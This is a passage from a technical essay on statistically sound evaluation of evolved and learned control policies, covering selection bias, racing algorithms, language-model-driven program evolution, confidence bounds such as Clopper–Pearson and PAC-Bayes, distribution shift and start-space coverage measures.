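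Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that 50 episodes are enough to maximise performance with any of the five algorithms. But in their own results, SSS scored higher with 10 episodes (0.213) than with 50 (0.123). They add that the best number of episodes would probably rise with a larger total budget and fall with a smaller one.

The right number also depends on how often the start states change. CMA-ES reached 0.571 with 20 episodes and a new table every 25 generations, but no more than 0.504 with a new table every generation, even at 200 episodes. Similarly, Milano and Nolfi (2018), in *Evolving Robust Solutions for Stochastically Varying Problems*, found that a few conditions that change over the generations gave better results than a larger number. *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2022) also reports that more evaluations per candidate are not always useful, and that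 evolution tolerated variations in the agent's actions much better than variations in its initial state.

A program can also choose the next start states by difficulty instead of at random. *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents* (2021) describes a method that estimates difficulty from how badly recent agents did and uses the estimate to set the conditions for later generations, including on a hard version of double-pole balancing. This can focus training on the agents' current weaknesses. But scores from these starts no longer estimate performance over the original start distribution, so the final controller needs a test from randomly drawn starts.

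### Choosing the winner from 500 retests

Pagliuca and Nolfi chose each run's winner by its retest score and reported the same score, so some selection bias remains. The retest is quite precise for a single controller. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error over 500 episodes is at most 0.5/√500, or about 0.022.

The winner is the best of many retested controllers, however. Evolution does not use the retest scores, so the 500 start states are independent of the controllers tested on them. In that case, the expected overstatement for the best of N controllers is at most

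0.022 × √(2 ln N).

For 40,000 controllers, this gives a bias of about 0.10. The real bias is probably much smaller, because the best candidates of neighbouring generations tend to be alike and their scores rise and fall together. Even a bias of 0.10 could not explain the difference between 0.364 and 0.571 for CMA-ES, but it could easily reverse the order of scores such as 0.552 and 0.567. Averaging over 40 runs doesn't remove the bias, since the winner is chosen the same way in every run. Testing each winner from 500 fresh start states would remove it and add less than 0.002 per cent to the run's budget.

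The same problem is more serious in Pagliuca and Nolfi's car-racing experiment, where the car could start anywhere on the circuit. They scored each candidate on three episodes and retested each generation's best on 25. The best controller from CMA-ES scored 5,078 on a measure based on distance travelled, 9 per cent more than the best human-designed driver's 4,659. Unlike the human-designed driver, that controller had the advantage of being picked as the best in its run and then as the best of 20 runs.

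A shared retest must also sample the start states that matter. In *Learning and evolution*, Pagliuca evolves controllers from random start states, then tests them all from the same eight fixed states to tell effective controllers from lucky ones. In each of those eight states, only one of the six numbers describing the cart and poles differs from zero. The test therefore doesn't check whether a controller can recover when the cart is off-centre and a pole is also leaning.

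### Racing the candidates

A developer can use fewer episodes overall by running more of them on candidates that are hard to rank. If a controller immediately drops a pole from ten different starts, testing it another 40 times is a waste. Racing methods keep testing only the candidates whose rank is still uncertain.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, added races to CMA-ES. Suppose the algorithm must pick the best k of N candidates. In every round, each undecided candidate runs one more episode, and the algorithm calculates a confidence interval around its mean return. With Hoeffding's inequality, the interval after t episodes extends on each side of the mean by

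R × √(ln(2/δ) / (2t)),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns and δ is the accepted probability of error. The algorithm accepts a candidate once its lower limit is above the upper limits of at least N − k others, and drops a candidate once its upper limit is below the lower limits of at least k others.

The race ends when the algorithm has accepted k candidates or reached a limit on the number of rounds. If it reaches the limit, the algorithm fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring candidates still in the race and raises the next generation's limit by half, up to 50. If the race finishes early, it lowers the next limit. All the intervals in a race must hold at once, so the algorithm divides δ among them, which makes each interval wider.

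These intervals are wide even without that correction. With returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding interval extends 0.19 on each side after 50 episodes, so the race can separate only candidates whose scores differ by at least about 0.38. Separating true success rates of 70 and 80 per cent would typically take about 740 episodes per candidate. Races are good at removing bad policies early in evolution but much less useful later, when the candidates' scores are close. In Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's runs, the limit started low and was at its maximum of 50 for most of the final phase.

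The alternative empirical Bernstein interval uses the measured standard deviation of the returns, σ:

σ × √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R × ln(3/δ) / t.

The Bernstein interval can be much narrower when returns vary little, according to *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the last term in its formula is large for small samples. If returns have a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 and a range of R = 1, and the allowed failure probability is δ = 0.05, the Bernstein interval becomes narrower than the Hoeffding interval only after about 130 episodes.

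Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, argue that races benefit when the number of new episodes between comparisons grows. The race then needs fewer comparisons, so fewer intervals must all hold and each can be narrower. A simpler method, uncertainty-handling CMA-ES, changes the number of episodes for the whole generation rather than concentrating them on close contenders.

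### Whether races work with varying start states

Pagliuca and Nolfi argue that methods for using fewer episodes under measurement noise do not carry over directly to start-state luck, because the two differ. Their examples include statistical tests that set the number of episodes, thresholds that an offspring must beat, and using the scores of similar candidates.

The objection holds for borrowed scores, because similar controllers can fail from different starts. It does not apply to a Hoeffding race in which every episode begins from a new random start state. A candidate's returns are then independent samples whose expected value is its true performance, and Hoeffding's inequality requires only that they fall within known limits, whatever their skew. A start that is easy for one candidate can still be hard for another. The guarantee would fail if the race reused start states from earlier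 generations, because evolution would already have adapted the candidates to them. A developer who keeps the same table of start states for 25 generations therefore can't treat the race's confidence level as valid for the whole start distribution.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's experiments support this reasoning on easier tasks but not on harder ones. All four tasks had random start states. In two, an underpowered car had to get out of a valley from a random position and speed, with noisy observations in one version. In the other two, a simulated swimmer with three or four segments started with random angular velocities.

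In the car task without noise, both kinds of race learned faster than ordinary CMA-ES and depended less on tuning. The races succeeded in more than 80 per cent of 500 runs with each of the nine settings tested, while ordinary CMA-ES did so with 18 of 32 settings.

The swimmer results are less favourable to races than the paper's conclusion that races improve both speed and robustness. With three segments, Bernstein races succeeded in more than half of the runs with six of nine settings, and Hoeffding races with five of nine. Ordinary CMA-ES did so with 11 of 12. With four segments, the races learned faster at first, but neither type was successful in the end, whereas ordinary CMA-ES succeeded in more than half of the runs with five of 12 settings. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspect that the limit of 50 episodes was too high, so each generation used too many episodes.

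They also report that Bernstein races beat Hoeffding races on the swimmers because the Bernstein intervals were narrower. But under their published formulas, the Bernstein interval cannot be narrower within 50 episodes, because its last term alone is wider than the whole Hoeffding interval. It is therefore unclear why the Bernstein races did better.

### Programs evolved by language models

Language models can now replace random mutation. The model receives a policy's code and test results and writes a changed version, and the system keeps the programs that score well. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Beyond Static Evaluation* for a simulated capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. Their system, FAMOU, evolved Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines.

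FAMOU first tests each program in three games against each opponent and then retests the leading programs in 20. In preliminary experiments, the three-game scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies that this comparison included only about 15 programs, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.6.

The selection set here consists mainly of opponents. FAMOU adds its own best programs to the set as they appear and gives extra weight to the opponent that its current best program handles worst. Li and colleagues compared it with two other systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which keep the opponents fixed. They held back five opponents for progress checks and the final test. Average win rates over three runs, in per cent, were as follows, with some of the seen rates calculated from the overall and unseen ones:

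| System and language model | Five seen opponents | Five unseen opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3 | 61.7 | 12.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8 | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| FAMOU, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6 | 53.0 | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3 | 33.5 | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2 | 26.2 | 19.0 |

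With DeepSeek's model, ShinkaEvolve did best against the seen opponents, but FAMOU did far better against the unseen ones. With Gemini, FAMOU had the largest gap of the three between seen and unseen results but still had the highest win rate against unseen opponents, so judging by the gap alone would have been misleading.

These results do not show which part of FAMOU helped. All the systems ran for 400 iterations, but FAMOU also used extra games for its retests. Li and colleagues removed its components one at a time, with a single run for each version. On a combined measure of wins and score margins, the full system scored 0.521, the version without the 20-game retests scored 0.385, and a version without any of the three special components scored 0.432. Scores from repeated runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 0.108, so chance could account for much of these differences.

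Opponents are a broader kind of variation than start states, because an opponent acts throughout the game and can exploit a program's mistakes, while a start state fixes only how the game begins. The gaps in the table therefore do not measure how well a program handles new start states against a familiar opponent. There is also no obvious distribution to draw opponents from, and a program's average can change with the choice of pool. For example, with DeepSeek's model, OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's in direct games despite their lower benchmark score.

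### Keeping old environments

A policy that adapts to new test conditions may get worse in the old ones. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by keeping every earlier environment and policy. GPT-5.2 writes both as Python code in three domains: grid mazes with locked doors, navigation around obstacles, and simulated city driving. The environments differ in layout, size and the behaviour of other road users, so they too cover more than start states.

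In each iteration, the language model writes several candidate policies for the latest environment, and the system keeps the best. The system runs each policy in each environment for 100 episodes. It uses the results to calculate a mixture, which is a set of probabilities for choosing one of the stored policies at the start of each episode. These probabilities maximise the mixture's average return in its worst stored environment. Finally, the language model writes several new environments, and the system adds the one in which the mixture does worst.

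For example, suppose an older policy succeeds in 100 per cent of episodes in one environment and 20 per cent in another, while the latest policy succeeds in 40 and 90 per cent. Using the older policy 38 per cent of the time and the latest policy otherwise gives a success rate of about 63 per cent in both environments. Compared with using only the latest policy, this raises the worst result from 40 to 63 per cent but lowers the average from 65 to 63, so a developer who wants the highest average would use only the latest policy.

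In the experiments, the latest policy did worse in some earlier environments, while the mixture maintained its performance across the stored set. This is a selection-set result, because the system chose the mixture's probabilities using those environments.

Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies in four environments that the process had not generated. In three standard mazes, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time. These mazes were much simpler than those the system had generated, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are a weak test of generalisation. In an unfamiliar town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71 and the latest policy 0.62. Each figure averages only two evolutionary runs, and the latest policy's scores had a standard deviation of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

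Selecting the hardest environments risks selecting impossible ones. COvolve restricts the language model to predefined functions intended to keep every environment solvable. Without such a safeguard, an unsolvable maze would look like the most useful addition to the set, because every policy would score zero in it.

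## What a random sample of test episodes can guarantee

A fresh test set can provide an estimate of a policy's true performance and a limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how bad that performance could be. The tester doesn't need to know how the policy works, but the episodes must be independent. Each must start from a new random draw from the same start distribution, and none may affect another.

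### Tests without a single failure

If a policy fails with probability p in an episode from a random start state, it completes n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, 300 episodes in a row succeed only 4.9 per cent of the time, and a larger p makes this rarer still. A tester who sees 300 episodes without a failure can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent. For other values of n, the upper limit is the p at which a clean run has a 5 per cent chance:

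p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Thirty clean episodes support a claim of "below 10 per cent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 per cent".

The 95 per cent confidence level applies to the test procedure, not to any particular policy that passes. Of 1,000 policies that each fail 1 per cent of the time, about 49 would pass the 300-episode test, and if a developer submits only bad policies, every pass is an error.

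The same formula gives the chance of missing part of the start space. A sample of 50 episodes has a 60 per cent chance of missing a region that holds 1 per cent of the start distribution, because 0.99^50 is 0.605. Even a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance of missing it, and if the distribution consists of 100 such regions, the sample misses about five of them on average. A run of 300 episodes without a failure therefore puts an upper bound on the total probability of failure, but the policy might still fail every time from a region that holds 0.9 per cent of the distribution.

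### Exact binomial and Hoeffding bounds

When some episodes fail, the number of successes still follows a binomial distribution. The standard lower limit on the success rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting at least as many successes as were observed.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, used a slightly tighter version on a robot that had learned from demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The demonstrations had no other objects on the table. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes when the researchers added objects that were not red, and in 4 of 50 when they added another red object. The lower limits on the success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, were 64.1 and 3.5 per cent. A user who needs a 60 per cent success rate could accept the policy in the first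 setting but not in the second.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually more cautious than it has to be, because successes come in whole numbers. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, but two testers with identical results can then report different limits. For 4 successes in 50, the limit could have been anywhere from 0.028, the Clopper–Pearson value, to 0.040. The researchers also checked the method in simulation, on five tasks with altered colours of objects or surroundings. For each task they calculated 100 limits, each from 40 episodes, and between 90 and 97 per cent of the limits held.

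Binomial bounds apply only to success or failure. For returns with intermediate values, such as the fraction of 1,000 steps that a cart controller completes, a tester can use Hoeffding's inequality, as the racing methods did. Its one-sided form gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J ≥ score − R × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where R is again the range of possible returns. A controller that scores 0.60 over 500 fresh episodes has a true performance of at least 0.545, at 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for success rates close to 0 or 1. From 300 clean episodes, it shows only that the failure rate is below 7.1 per cent, when the exact limit is 1 per cent.

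A related result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, bounds the whole distribution of returns with a margin of the same size. After 50 episodes the margin is 0.17, so if 10 per cent of the sampled returns fall below a threshold, the true share below it is at most 27 per cent. This holds for all thresholds at once. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter version of the inequality to bound the whole distribution, because a policy with a good average may occasionally do very badly.

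### Random opponents in the prisoner's dilemma

Evolutionary researchers needed such guarantees for coevolution, in which candidates earn their scores by playing each other. The score then depends on who else is in the population, so a rising score need not mean better play. Chong, Tiňo and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, defined a strategy's true performance as its average result against all possible opponents and estimated it from N random ones. The opponent takes the place of the start state. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

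R² / (4Nε²).

This formula does not include the number of possible opponents, so a random sample works as well for a very large strategy space as for a small one. But Chebyshev's inequality assumes very little, so it requires large samples. For returns between 0 and 1, an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires 2,000 tests under Chebyshev's inequality, 738 under Hoeffding's inequality, and at most 385 under a normal approximation.

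Chong and colleagues checked the bound on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three levels of cooperation. If players remember only the previous move, there are 59,049 possible strategies, few enough to calculate true performance directly. For 4,000 randomly chosen strategies, large errors were rarer than the bound allows. Estimating the variance of the results from a second set of opponents can tighten the bound. In one example with 10,000 opponents in each set, this lowered it by about 30 per cent.

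A later paper, *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Chong, Tiňo and colleagues, 2012), switched to the normal approximation and used the Berry–Esseen theorem to bound its error. The researchers judged 2,000 opponents sufficient. With 50 opponents, the estimated bound ranged from 0.12 to 1.10 across ten strategies. A bound above 1 is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

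The normal approximation is worst when results hardly vary, as with a policy that nearly always succeeds. If 300 test episodes produce no failures, the measured standard deviation is zero, so the approximation gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error. The exact binomial bound still allows for a failure rate above zero.

### Guarantees for many candidates

All of these limits assume that the tester fixed the policy before drawing the start states. A developer who tests 1,000 candidates and keeps one with a clean run has given luck 1,000 chances. The union bound allows for this by adding up the chances of error. The probability that any of m candidates with a failure rate of ε or more gets through n episodes cleanly is at most m(1 − ε)^n. To keep it below δ, it is enough that

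n ≥ (ln m + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 candidates, a failure rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, each candidate needs about 990 episodes. With a million candidates, each would need about 1,680, because the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The developer could instead test only the winner, after selecting it. Scoring the 1,000 candidates on 20 episodes each, picking one, and running it from 299 fresh start states takes 20,299 episodes instead of about 990,000. With so few episodes per candidate, the scores may lead the developer to pick a worse policy, which might then fail the fresh test, but they cannot make the test invalid.

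If training or evolution adapts the policies to the start states, the union bound must cover every policy that the search could have produced. Labiad and colleagues kept the number of possible policies manageable by limiting the search to a few comparisons. Without such a limit, one could count all possible networks, but a small network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible settings. The formula then requires 2.2 million episodes without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

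PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace this count with a measure of how much training changed the policy. Before seeing the start states, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over policies. Training produces another distribution, Q, from which the agent draws a policy for each episode. In a standard form of the bound, for returns between 0 and 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

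J(Q) ≥ score(Q) − √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if P and Q are the same and grows as Q concentrates on policies that were unlikely under P. If P gives 1,000 candidates equal probability and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, the same term as in the union bound.

A PAC-Bayes bound can use the score from the training start states, so the developer doesn't have to hold any back, but the margin is wider. With 1,000 start states and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.06 for a divergence of 0, 0.17 for 50 and 0.71 for 1,000. A test from 1,000 fresh start states has a margin of 0.04 however much training changed the policy. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when start states are scarce and training makes only modest changes to a good initial distribution.

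Guaranteeing that training will find a near-optimal policy is harder than testing a finished one. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the best general guarantee for a finite environment requires episodes in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the cube of the episode length. The number of episodes needed to test a finished policy doesn't depend on the number of states.

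### Random tests of a driving system

Software testers use the same formula to decide when to stop. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, calculated how many random tests a program needs before further tests stop reaching new code. Each statement in the program runs in every test, in some tests or in none. A program with s statements therefore has 3^s possible descriptions, and putting this number in place of m gives

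n ≥ (s × ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The researchers tried the bound on TCP, an automated driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator, where a single run can take several minutes. They had 2,400 runs, from 300 routes in each of eight urban environments. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the bound requires 715 runs for a file of 128 statements. For each file, they drew 50 random subsets of the required size and compared their code coverage with that of all 2,400 runs. The typical subset matched the full set in every file they list except one, where it fell short by one percentage point. This shows that coverage had levelled off within the available runs, though the full set could have missed rare situations.

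In a second study, of 7,198 Java classes, doubling the number of tests raised coverage by more than 10 percentage points in only 22. Walkinshaw and colleagues suspect that those classes contain large portions of code that run only under rare conditions. The formula can't rule this out, because it limits the chance that the next test will behave in a new way, but not how much code that test could reach.

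For a learned driving policy, code coverage is also a poor substitute for a failure rate. A neural network executes mostly the same statements whether the car stops in time or crashes, because the difference is in the numbers it calculates. The 715 runs are therefore little evidence of safety. If runs were scored as successes or failures, 715 successes from random start states with no failures would support a failure rate below 0.42 per cent.

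### Comparing two policies

Comparing policies often takes more episodes than robot researchers can run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, three policies for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in 15 of 18, 11 of 17 and 4 of 23 episodes. If the episodes were independent, these results are enough to place the third policy last but not to rank the other two. An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level needs about 290 episodes per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70 and 80 per cent.

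One way to compare two policies is to calculate a lower limit on the performance of the apparently better one and an upper limit on the performance of the other, each at 97.5 per cent confidence. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the first policy is better, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Vincent and colleagues used this method to confirm that the robot model RT-2 outperformed another, VC-1, in three settings. The limits also show how good each policy is, unlike a test of the difference alone.

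When both policies run from the same start states, the tester can analyse the difference in each pair of results. Chong and colleagues (2012) did this for two prisoner's dilemma strategies with true win rates of 0.42 and 0.31. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in four of ten repetitions with 50 shared opponents, and in all ten with 400.

A tester who gets an unclear result after 20 episodes may want to run 20 more and test again. With an ordinary test, this is a form of p-hacking, because every extra analysis raises the probability of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the tester checks five times at equal intervals using a nominal 5 per cent test, the tester will find a significant difference about 14 per cent of the time.

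Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present STEP, a method that allows a check after every pair of episodes. The tester first chooses an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of episodes. STEP counts each policy's successes, and a table calculated in advance gives the decision for every combination of counts, either to declare one policy better or to continue. The table spreads the permitted error over the whole test, so the total stays within the limit even for the pair in which it is hardest to recognise that one policy is no better than the other. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum number of episodes, the test ends without a decision.

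STEP stops early when one policy is clearly better and runs more episodes when the two are close. Snyder and colleagues report that it needed up to 32 per cent fewer episodes than the best earlier sequential methods, with the largest savings in the hardest comparisons. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated episodes. Because STEP uses only the two totals, it ignores which start states each policy failed from.

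### Reused start states and dependent episodes

Many benchmarks supply a file of fixed start states. A file drawn at random can support a guarantee for the first policy tested on it, but each later policy may depend on earlier results. This weakens the guarantee only a little if the developer learns only whether each policy passed. Suppose the developer tries up to ten policies in turn and stops at the first clean run. The only feedback before then is "failed", so the file can influence only the choice among at most ten policies. By the union bound, 528 clean episodes then support the claim that 299 would support for a single policy. If the developer instead studies the failures and retrains on those start states, the file is now training data and no longer supports the claim.

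Episodes can also depend on each other, as repeats from one start state do. If the start state settles the outcome, 300 episodes without a failure from 30 start states give an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent episodes would give. Episodes can also be dependent because equipment carries its condition over from one to the next, like the swinging pole in Lange and colleagues' tests. The distribution that episodes come from can also change during a test, and Vincent and colleagues give the example of light changing as the sun sets.

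Vincent and colleagues also warn against testing until the results look good. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes takes about 1,900 episodes, on average, to produce 300 successes in a row. A tester who waits for such a run and reports only those 300 episodes could certify almost any policy. They advise writing down the number of episodes and the rule for drawing start states before the test begins.

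### The wrong start distribution

Even a perfectly random test describes only the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose that 90 per cent of the test's start states are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and that a policy succeeds from 95 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. Its expected score is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895.

If easy and hard start states are equally common in use, its true performance there is

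0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675.

With 179 successes in 200 test episodes, the exact lower limit on the success rate is about 0.85. This limit is correct for the test distribution but far too high for the start states the agent meets in use. Ten times as many episodes with the same success rate would raise the limit to 0.88.

If the tester knows both distributions, reweighting the results can correct the estimate. Each episode gets a weight equal to its start state's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. Here, easy episodes get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and hard ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is 0.675, but it depends heavily on the 20 hard episodes. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

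200² / (180 × 0.56² + 20 × 5²) ≈ 72.

The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.055, about the same as an estimate from 72 episodes drawn from the distribution in use. Running 100 easy and 100 hard episodes instead would reduce the standard error to 0.027 with the same total number of episodes.

Weighting also weakens the guarantee, because a single hard episode can now contribute 5 to the weighted average. R is therefore 5, and the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.09 to 0.43. The tester can get a tighter lower limit by calculating a separate exact limit for each group, at 97.5 per cent confidence, and combining the two in the proportions found in use. With 171 successes in 180 easy episodes and 8 in 20 hard ones, this gives a lower limit of about 0.55. Reporting the two groups separately also lets users apply their own proportions.

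Reweighting can't help if the test contains no hard start states, since there are no results from those states to weight. Steier describes the same problem for policies learned from recorded data. If the data omit states that a better policy would visit, no amount of such data can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions.

A tester who doesn't know the start distribution in use can still give a guarantee if it can differ from the test distribution only by a limited amount. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of start states. For returns between 0 and 1, performance in use can be at most d below performance on the test distribution. With d = 0.05, 300 test episodes without a failure support a failure rate in use below 6 per cent. In the easy-and-hard example, d is 0.4, so a true performance of 0.895 on the test distribution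 guarantees only that performance in use is at least 0.495.

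## Measuring how much of the start space a test covers

A policy can pass a test on randomly sampled start states and still fail from every start state in a region the sample missed. Testers therefore want to know how much of the start space, the set of all possible start states, their episodes have covered. The answer depends on whether they measure coverage by the volume of the space, by how likely the start states are to occur in use, or by the different behaviours the policy shows from them.

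### Volume, probability and behaviour

Suppose the long pole in the cart task can start anywhere between upright and a tilt of 10 degrees, and a tester divides this range into ten intervals of one degree. In use, 91 per cent of episodes start in the lowest interval and 1 per cent in each of the other nine. If the tilt is below 1 degree, the controller steadies the pole with small pushes. Between 1 and 9 degrees it first makes a long run along the track, and above 9 degrees it drops the pole. The table compares three tests, each with one start state in every interval listed:

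| Intervals tested | Volume | Probability | Behaviours seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four from 0 to 4 degrees | 40% | 94% | 2 of 3 |
| All eight from 1 to 9 degrees | 80% | 8% | 1 of 3 |
| 0–1, 4–5 and 9–10 degrees | 30% | 93% | 3 of 3 |

Each test ranks first on a different measure. The eight starts between 1 and 9 degrees cover most of the volume but miss the most common starts and the failure. The three widely spaced starts cover the least volume but reveal the failure.

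Probability matters most for estimating true performance, because a region where agents rarely start has little effect on the average. Volume is useful when the tester doesn't know the start distribution in use. Behaviour is closest to what a developer needs when looking for faults, but it depends on the policy. Another controller, for example, might drop the pole from 6 degrees. In the table, one start state counts as covering its whole interval, so a controller that fails only between 4.6 and 4.7 degrees could pass a test that covers all ten intervals.

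### The grid of 625 start states

A grid covers a volume of the start space by trying every combination of a few values of each variable. The best-known grid in neuroevolution is used in a harder version of the double-pole task, in which the controller gets no velocity readings. In *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996) evolved networks that solved this version. Researchers working on the task also ran each promising controller from the grid's 625 start states, for 1,000 steps each, and accepted it as a solution only if it succeeded from at least 200 of them.

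The grid has 5⁴ = 625 start states, which combine five values each of the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the long pole's angle and the long pole's angular velocity. With each variable's range scaled to run from 0 to 1, the five values are 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. NEAT's controllers succeeded from 286 of the 625 states on average, or 46 per cent. That average includes only controllers that had already succeeded from at least 200 of these states, so the same grid was used to select the controllers and to score them. The 46 per cent also isn't a success rate for any natural distribution of start states, since two of the five values of each variable lie close to the ends of its range.

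Hadjiivanov and Blair (2020), in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*, object that such a grid can include start states from which no controller could recover. They simulated a cart and long pole starting at rest, and pushed the cart in one direction with the full 10 newtons until it reached the end of the track. From a tilt of 36 degrees, the pole never got past vertical if the cart started 1.2 m or more from the centre. The cart has to move in the direction the pole leans, so it can run out of track when the pole leans towards the nearer end.

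The number of infeasible states among the 625 start states depends on the ranges behind the five values. If the angle's range extends to the failure limit of 36 degrees, the steepest tilt in the grid is 32.4 degrees, and a cart starting 2.16 m from the centre would have only 24 cm of track to correct it. If the range covers only a few degrees, far fewer starts may be infeasible. Hadjiivanov and Blair did not check the 625 states one by one, so it is unclear how many of NEAT's 339 failures another controller could have avoided.

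Hadjiivanov and Blair replaced the grid with one whose start states they expected to be recoverable. It combines nine cart positions within 1.2 m of the centre with eleven tilts of up to 15 degrees, giving 99 start states. In each of 50 runs, their own evolutionary method, Cortex, produced a controller that balanced the poles for 200,000 steps from all 99. This result is not comparable with 286 out of 625, because the cart and poles always start at rest in the new grid, and evolution continued until a controller passed the test or the run reached 1,000 generations. Hadjiivanov and Blair acknowledge that a fuller test would also vary the starting velocities.

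Software testers have a similar problem with code that no input can reach. Walkinshaw and colleagues explain that a tester who sees 80 per cent of a program's code run can't tell whether the tests are incomplete or the other 20 per cent can never run. A grid score of 46 per cent may likewise reflect a weak controller or impossible start states.

Grids also become impractical as the number of variables grows. Trying five values for each of the six numbers that describe the cart and poles would take 15,625 start states. If a robot faces five objects, each with two coordinates and a rotation, there are 15 variables, and five values for each give 5¹⁵ combinations, or about 30 billion. Testing them all at 1,000 episodes a second would take almost a year.

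### Spreading start states without a full grid

Latin hypercube sampling lets the tester choose the number of start states, n, regardless of how many variables there are. The tester divides the range of each variable into n equal intervals and uses every interval exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, variable j in start state i has the value

x_ij = (π_j(i) − u_ij) / n,

where π_j is a random reordering of the numbers 1 to n, drawn separately for each variable, and u_ij is a random number between 0 and 1. With 625 start states, the sample includes 625 different cart positions, while the grid includes five. If the variables affect the return mostly independently of one another, the average return is also more precise than one from the same number of independent draws.

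A Latin hypercube sample can still miss combinations of values. For example, the cart may fail only when all six of its numbers are in the top fifth of their ranges. That region is 1/15,625 of the start space by volume, so a sample of 625 start states has at least a 96 per cent chance of missing it. Each interval can be used only once, so the start states are not independent, and the exact binomial limits for independent episodes do not apply.

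Discrepancy measures how evenly a set of start states fills the space. Take any box that extends from the corner where all variables are 0, and compare the share of start states inside it with its share of the volume. The star discrepancy is the largest difference over all such boxes:

D* = max |(start states in the box)/n − volume of the box|.

With a single variable, ten start states at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 have a discrepancy of 0.05. If all ten lie below 0.5, it is at least 0.5. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality connects this number to the score:

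|score − average return over the volume| ≤ V × D*,

where V measures how much the return varies over the space. The inequality assumes that the start state determines the return. For policies that either succeed or fail, V is usually infinite once there are two or more variables, unless the boundary between success and failure runs parallel to the axes. The inequality then guarantees nothing, although evenly spread start states may still work well in practice. A low discrepancy also leaves room for gaps, since a value of 0.05 permits an empty box with 5 per cent of the volume.

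Dispersion measures the largest gap directly. It is the distance from the most isolated point in the start space to the nearest tested start state:

h = max over s of (min over i of distance(s, s_i)).

If the return can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every start state is within distance h of a tested one, then no start state can have a return more than L × h below that of its nearest tested neighbour. This bound applies to every start state, not just to the average. But balancing a pole has no such L, because a tiny extra tilt can turn a success into a failure.

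Dispersion also shows that no arrangement of fewer start states can leave gaps as small as those in the grid of 30 billion points. Let the distance between two start states be the largest difference in any single variable. The states within distance h of a tested one then form a cube with sides of length 2h. Filling a d-dimensional space takes at least (1/(2h))^d of these cubes, which for h = 0.1 and 15 variables is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

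Combinatorial testing avoids this growth by covering only combinations of a few variables at a time. With k variables at v levels each, the number of combinations of t variables is

C(k, t) × v^t,

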